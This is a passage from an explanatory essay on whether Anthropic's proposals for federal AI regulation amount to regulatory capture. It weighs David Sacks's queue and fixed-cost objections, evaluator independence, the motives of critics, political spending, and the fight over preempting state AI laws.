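| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Frontier developers | The government, before training or release | Anthropic follows weaker versions of some voluntarily |

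### The case for capture

David Sacks has made the accusation most persistently. In October 2025 he said Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened American start-ups. In August 2026, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called Amodei's plan a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said every model would have to wait its turn to be tested, and he expected China to win while American companies waited.

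Sacks's argument about queues does not require anyone to be corrupt. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agency can test ten models a year and developers submit twelve. After three years, six models are waiting and a new one waits about seven months. A large developer can keep selling last year's model while it waits, but a start-up with a single product may run out of money.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that audits are a fixed cost, which large companies can absorb easily but start-ups cannot. The column also objects to Amodei's first essay on pacing, of 12 September, which asked the leading companies to slow down together and to give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops. Amodei wrote that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions. Competitors who agree to slow product development may be forming a cartel, and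 the column presents his request as a way to make one legal.

Amodei named METR as a suitable organisation to do the evaluating. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested early in Anthropic, have funded much of the AI safety movement. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) concludes that Amodei's auditors would be his own associates. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) names several former Biden administration officials whom Anthropic has hired, as well as policy staff who had worked for Republicans.

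The combined case against Anthropic is that it frightens the public, helps write the law, can easily afford to comply, and faces inspectors who share its donors and outlook. A rule that slowed every developer equally would also preserve the lead of those in front. All of this could be true even if Amodei is sincere.

The worry extends beyond the right. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues that Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

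### How much a threshold changes

A hypothetical example shows when the argument about fixed costs works. Suppose tests, audits and staff cost every developer the same $10 million a year, and the law either exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue or does not.

| | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 billion | $600 million | $50 million |
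| Cost if the law covers everyone | 0.025% of revenue | 1.7% | 20% |
| Cost with the exemption | 0.025% | 1.7% | nothing |

Without the exemption, compliance could ruin the small developer but would hardly affect the large one. The exemption gives the small developer an advantage over both of the others. The medium developer has the best grounds for complaint, because the share of its revenue that it spends on compliance is almost 70 times the large developer's. It would also have had a reason to keep its revenue just below $500 million. Legislators could soften this by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

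Townhall writes that under a law based on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". Under Anthropic's published proposals, being below the threshold would help startups, since only companies above it have to comply. The argument applies better to medium-sized developers, or to a later law that lowers the threshold. Once an agency exists, it may well expand its authority, and Anthropic's framework provides for a review of the criteria at least once a year.

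The objection about queues also depends on the details of each proposal. Anthropic's June framework includes regular evaluations and would let officials act after specific violations, so most releases would not have to wait for approval. Amodei's November principles come closer to what Sacks fears, because testing would be compulsory and the government could block even training. The 60-to-90-day wait would apply only to using a model for AI research, and a company could still sell the model during it.

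Sacks would rather rely on product liability, Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Companies that cause damage would pay for it, and there would be no queue. Liability has the advantage of growing with the harm, but it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. A start-up worth $20 million loses no more from a $1 billion cyberattack than from a $20 million one. Anthropic's June framework kept liability alongside testing, which answers Townhall's complaint that Amodei did not mention liability in his September essay.

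The concern about evaluators is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's framework says they should have no financial interest in the developer, and suggests paying them from a common fund and assigning them at random in important cases. But the October draft let companies pay the evaluators directly and required no licence. Sacks and the safety advocates who criticised the draft have a similar worry about this, though Sacks wants no such system and the advocates want a stricter one.

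The wording of the proposals also suggests close contact between Anthropic and advocacy groups. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, has a passage on overriding state laws that is almost word for word the same as the one in Anthropic's framework. One side probably used the other's text, or both worked from a common draft. Such borrowing is routine in politics, and the shared passage preserves companies' liability, which the industry would normally like to limit. But the overlap means that the group's agreement with Anthropic on this point is not independent support.

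### What the accusers stand to gain

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and served as President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026. He defended the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which officials blocked the models within hours and without a hearing. That is hard to reconcile with his objection to an agency that could block models after a hearing. In November he predicted that Democrats would use model approvals for censorship, as Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports. That danger is real wherever officials have wide discretion. Anthropic's framework is meant to limit it by confining the agency to four risks and letting developers appeal to a court.

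Nvidia sells chips to AI developers around the world and would lose sales under the export controls Amodei wants. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that Amodei thought AI so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied thinking this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the two as on opposite sides over China and open-source AI throughout 2026. Anthropic buys computing that runs partly on Nvidia's chips, so it takes some risk in quarrelling with Huang.

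| Accuser | What they could gain | Why the argument may still be right |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Fewer rules for the kind of start-ups his firm backs | Queues can delay products even if the regulators are honest |
| Nvidia | Chip sales to China | Export controls do burden Anthropic's foreign competitors |
| Meta and other publishers of open models | Freedom to publish parameters | Some duties are impossible to fulfil after publication |
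| Andreessen Horowitz | Higher value for its AI investments | Fixed costs hurt small companies that have no exemption |
| OpenAI | Customers who might otherwise choose Anthropic | It knows what such models can do |
| Safety advocates who want stricter laws | Donations, influence and perhaps work as evaluators | They identified clauses that favour developers |

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that incumbents would write the rules and "close the club behind them", and that Amodei had said nothing about who would restrain the officials. Le Pogam has less to gain than most of the other opponents, because his company would probably be far below any of the proposed thresholds. A start-up founder may still worry about the law that applies once his company has grown.

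Both sides also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single, light national standard over separate state laws, and it chose Bores as an early target. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta financed its own committees for state elections. Such spending can buy influence for good laws as well as bad ones, but it makes Anthropic a political donor as well as an adviser.

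### Influence that weakens the rules

Capture can also mean that companies persuade the government to regulate too little. The main example in American AI policy is the effort to stop states from regulating. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. *Trump renews effort to block states from regulating AI* (Duffy, 2025) reports that the Senate removed the ban almost unanimously, and that Trump then drafted an executive order with a similar aim. The order repeated an argument by Altman and others in the industry that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the plan a subsidy to large technology companies.

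Anthropic's lobbying against the ban angered White House officials. In *The New York Times*, Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" because it would have left the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. A company that wanted only the lightest possible regulation would not have opposed the ban. The October draft is therefore more surprising, because it would have replaced important parts of the state laws that Anthropic had helped to pass.

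Nobody has shown capture in the strict sense in either direction. Congress has not enacted any of Anthropic's federal proposals, and the state laws it supported exempt small developers from most duties. The ten-year ban failed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state laws. If it passes, its value to the public will depend on whether the new federal duties are stronger than the state duties they replace.

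Influence on such a bill is hard to trace. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal dockets about AI and found that businesses' comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length. They found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But Anthropic sent its draft privately to a few congressional offices, so a study of public comments would not have included it.
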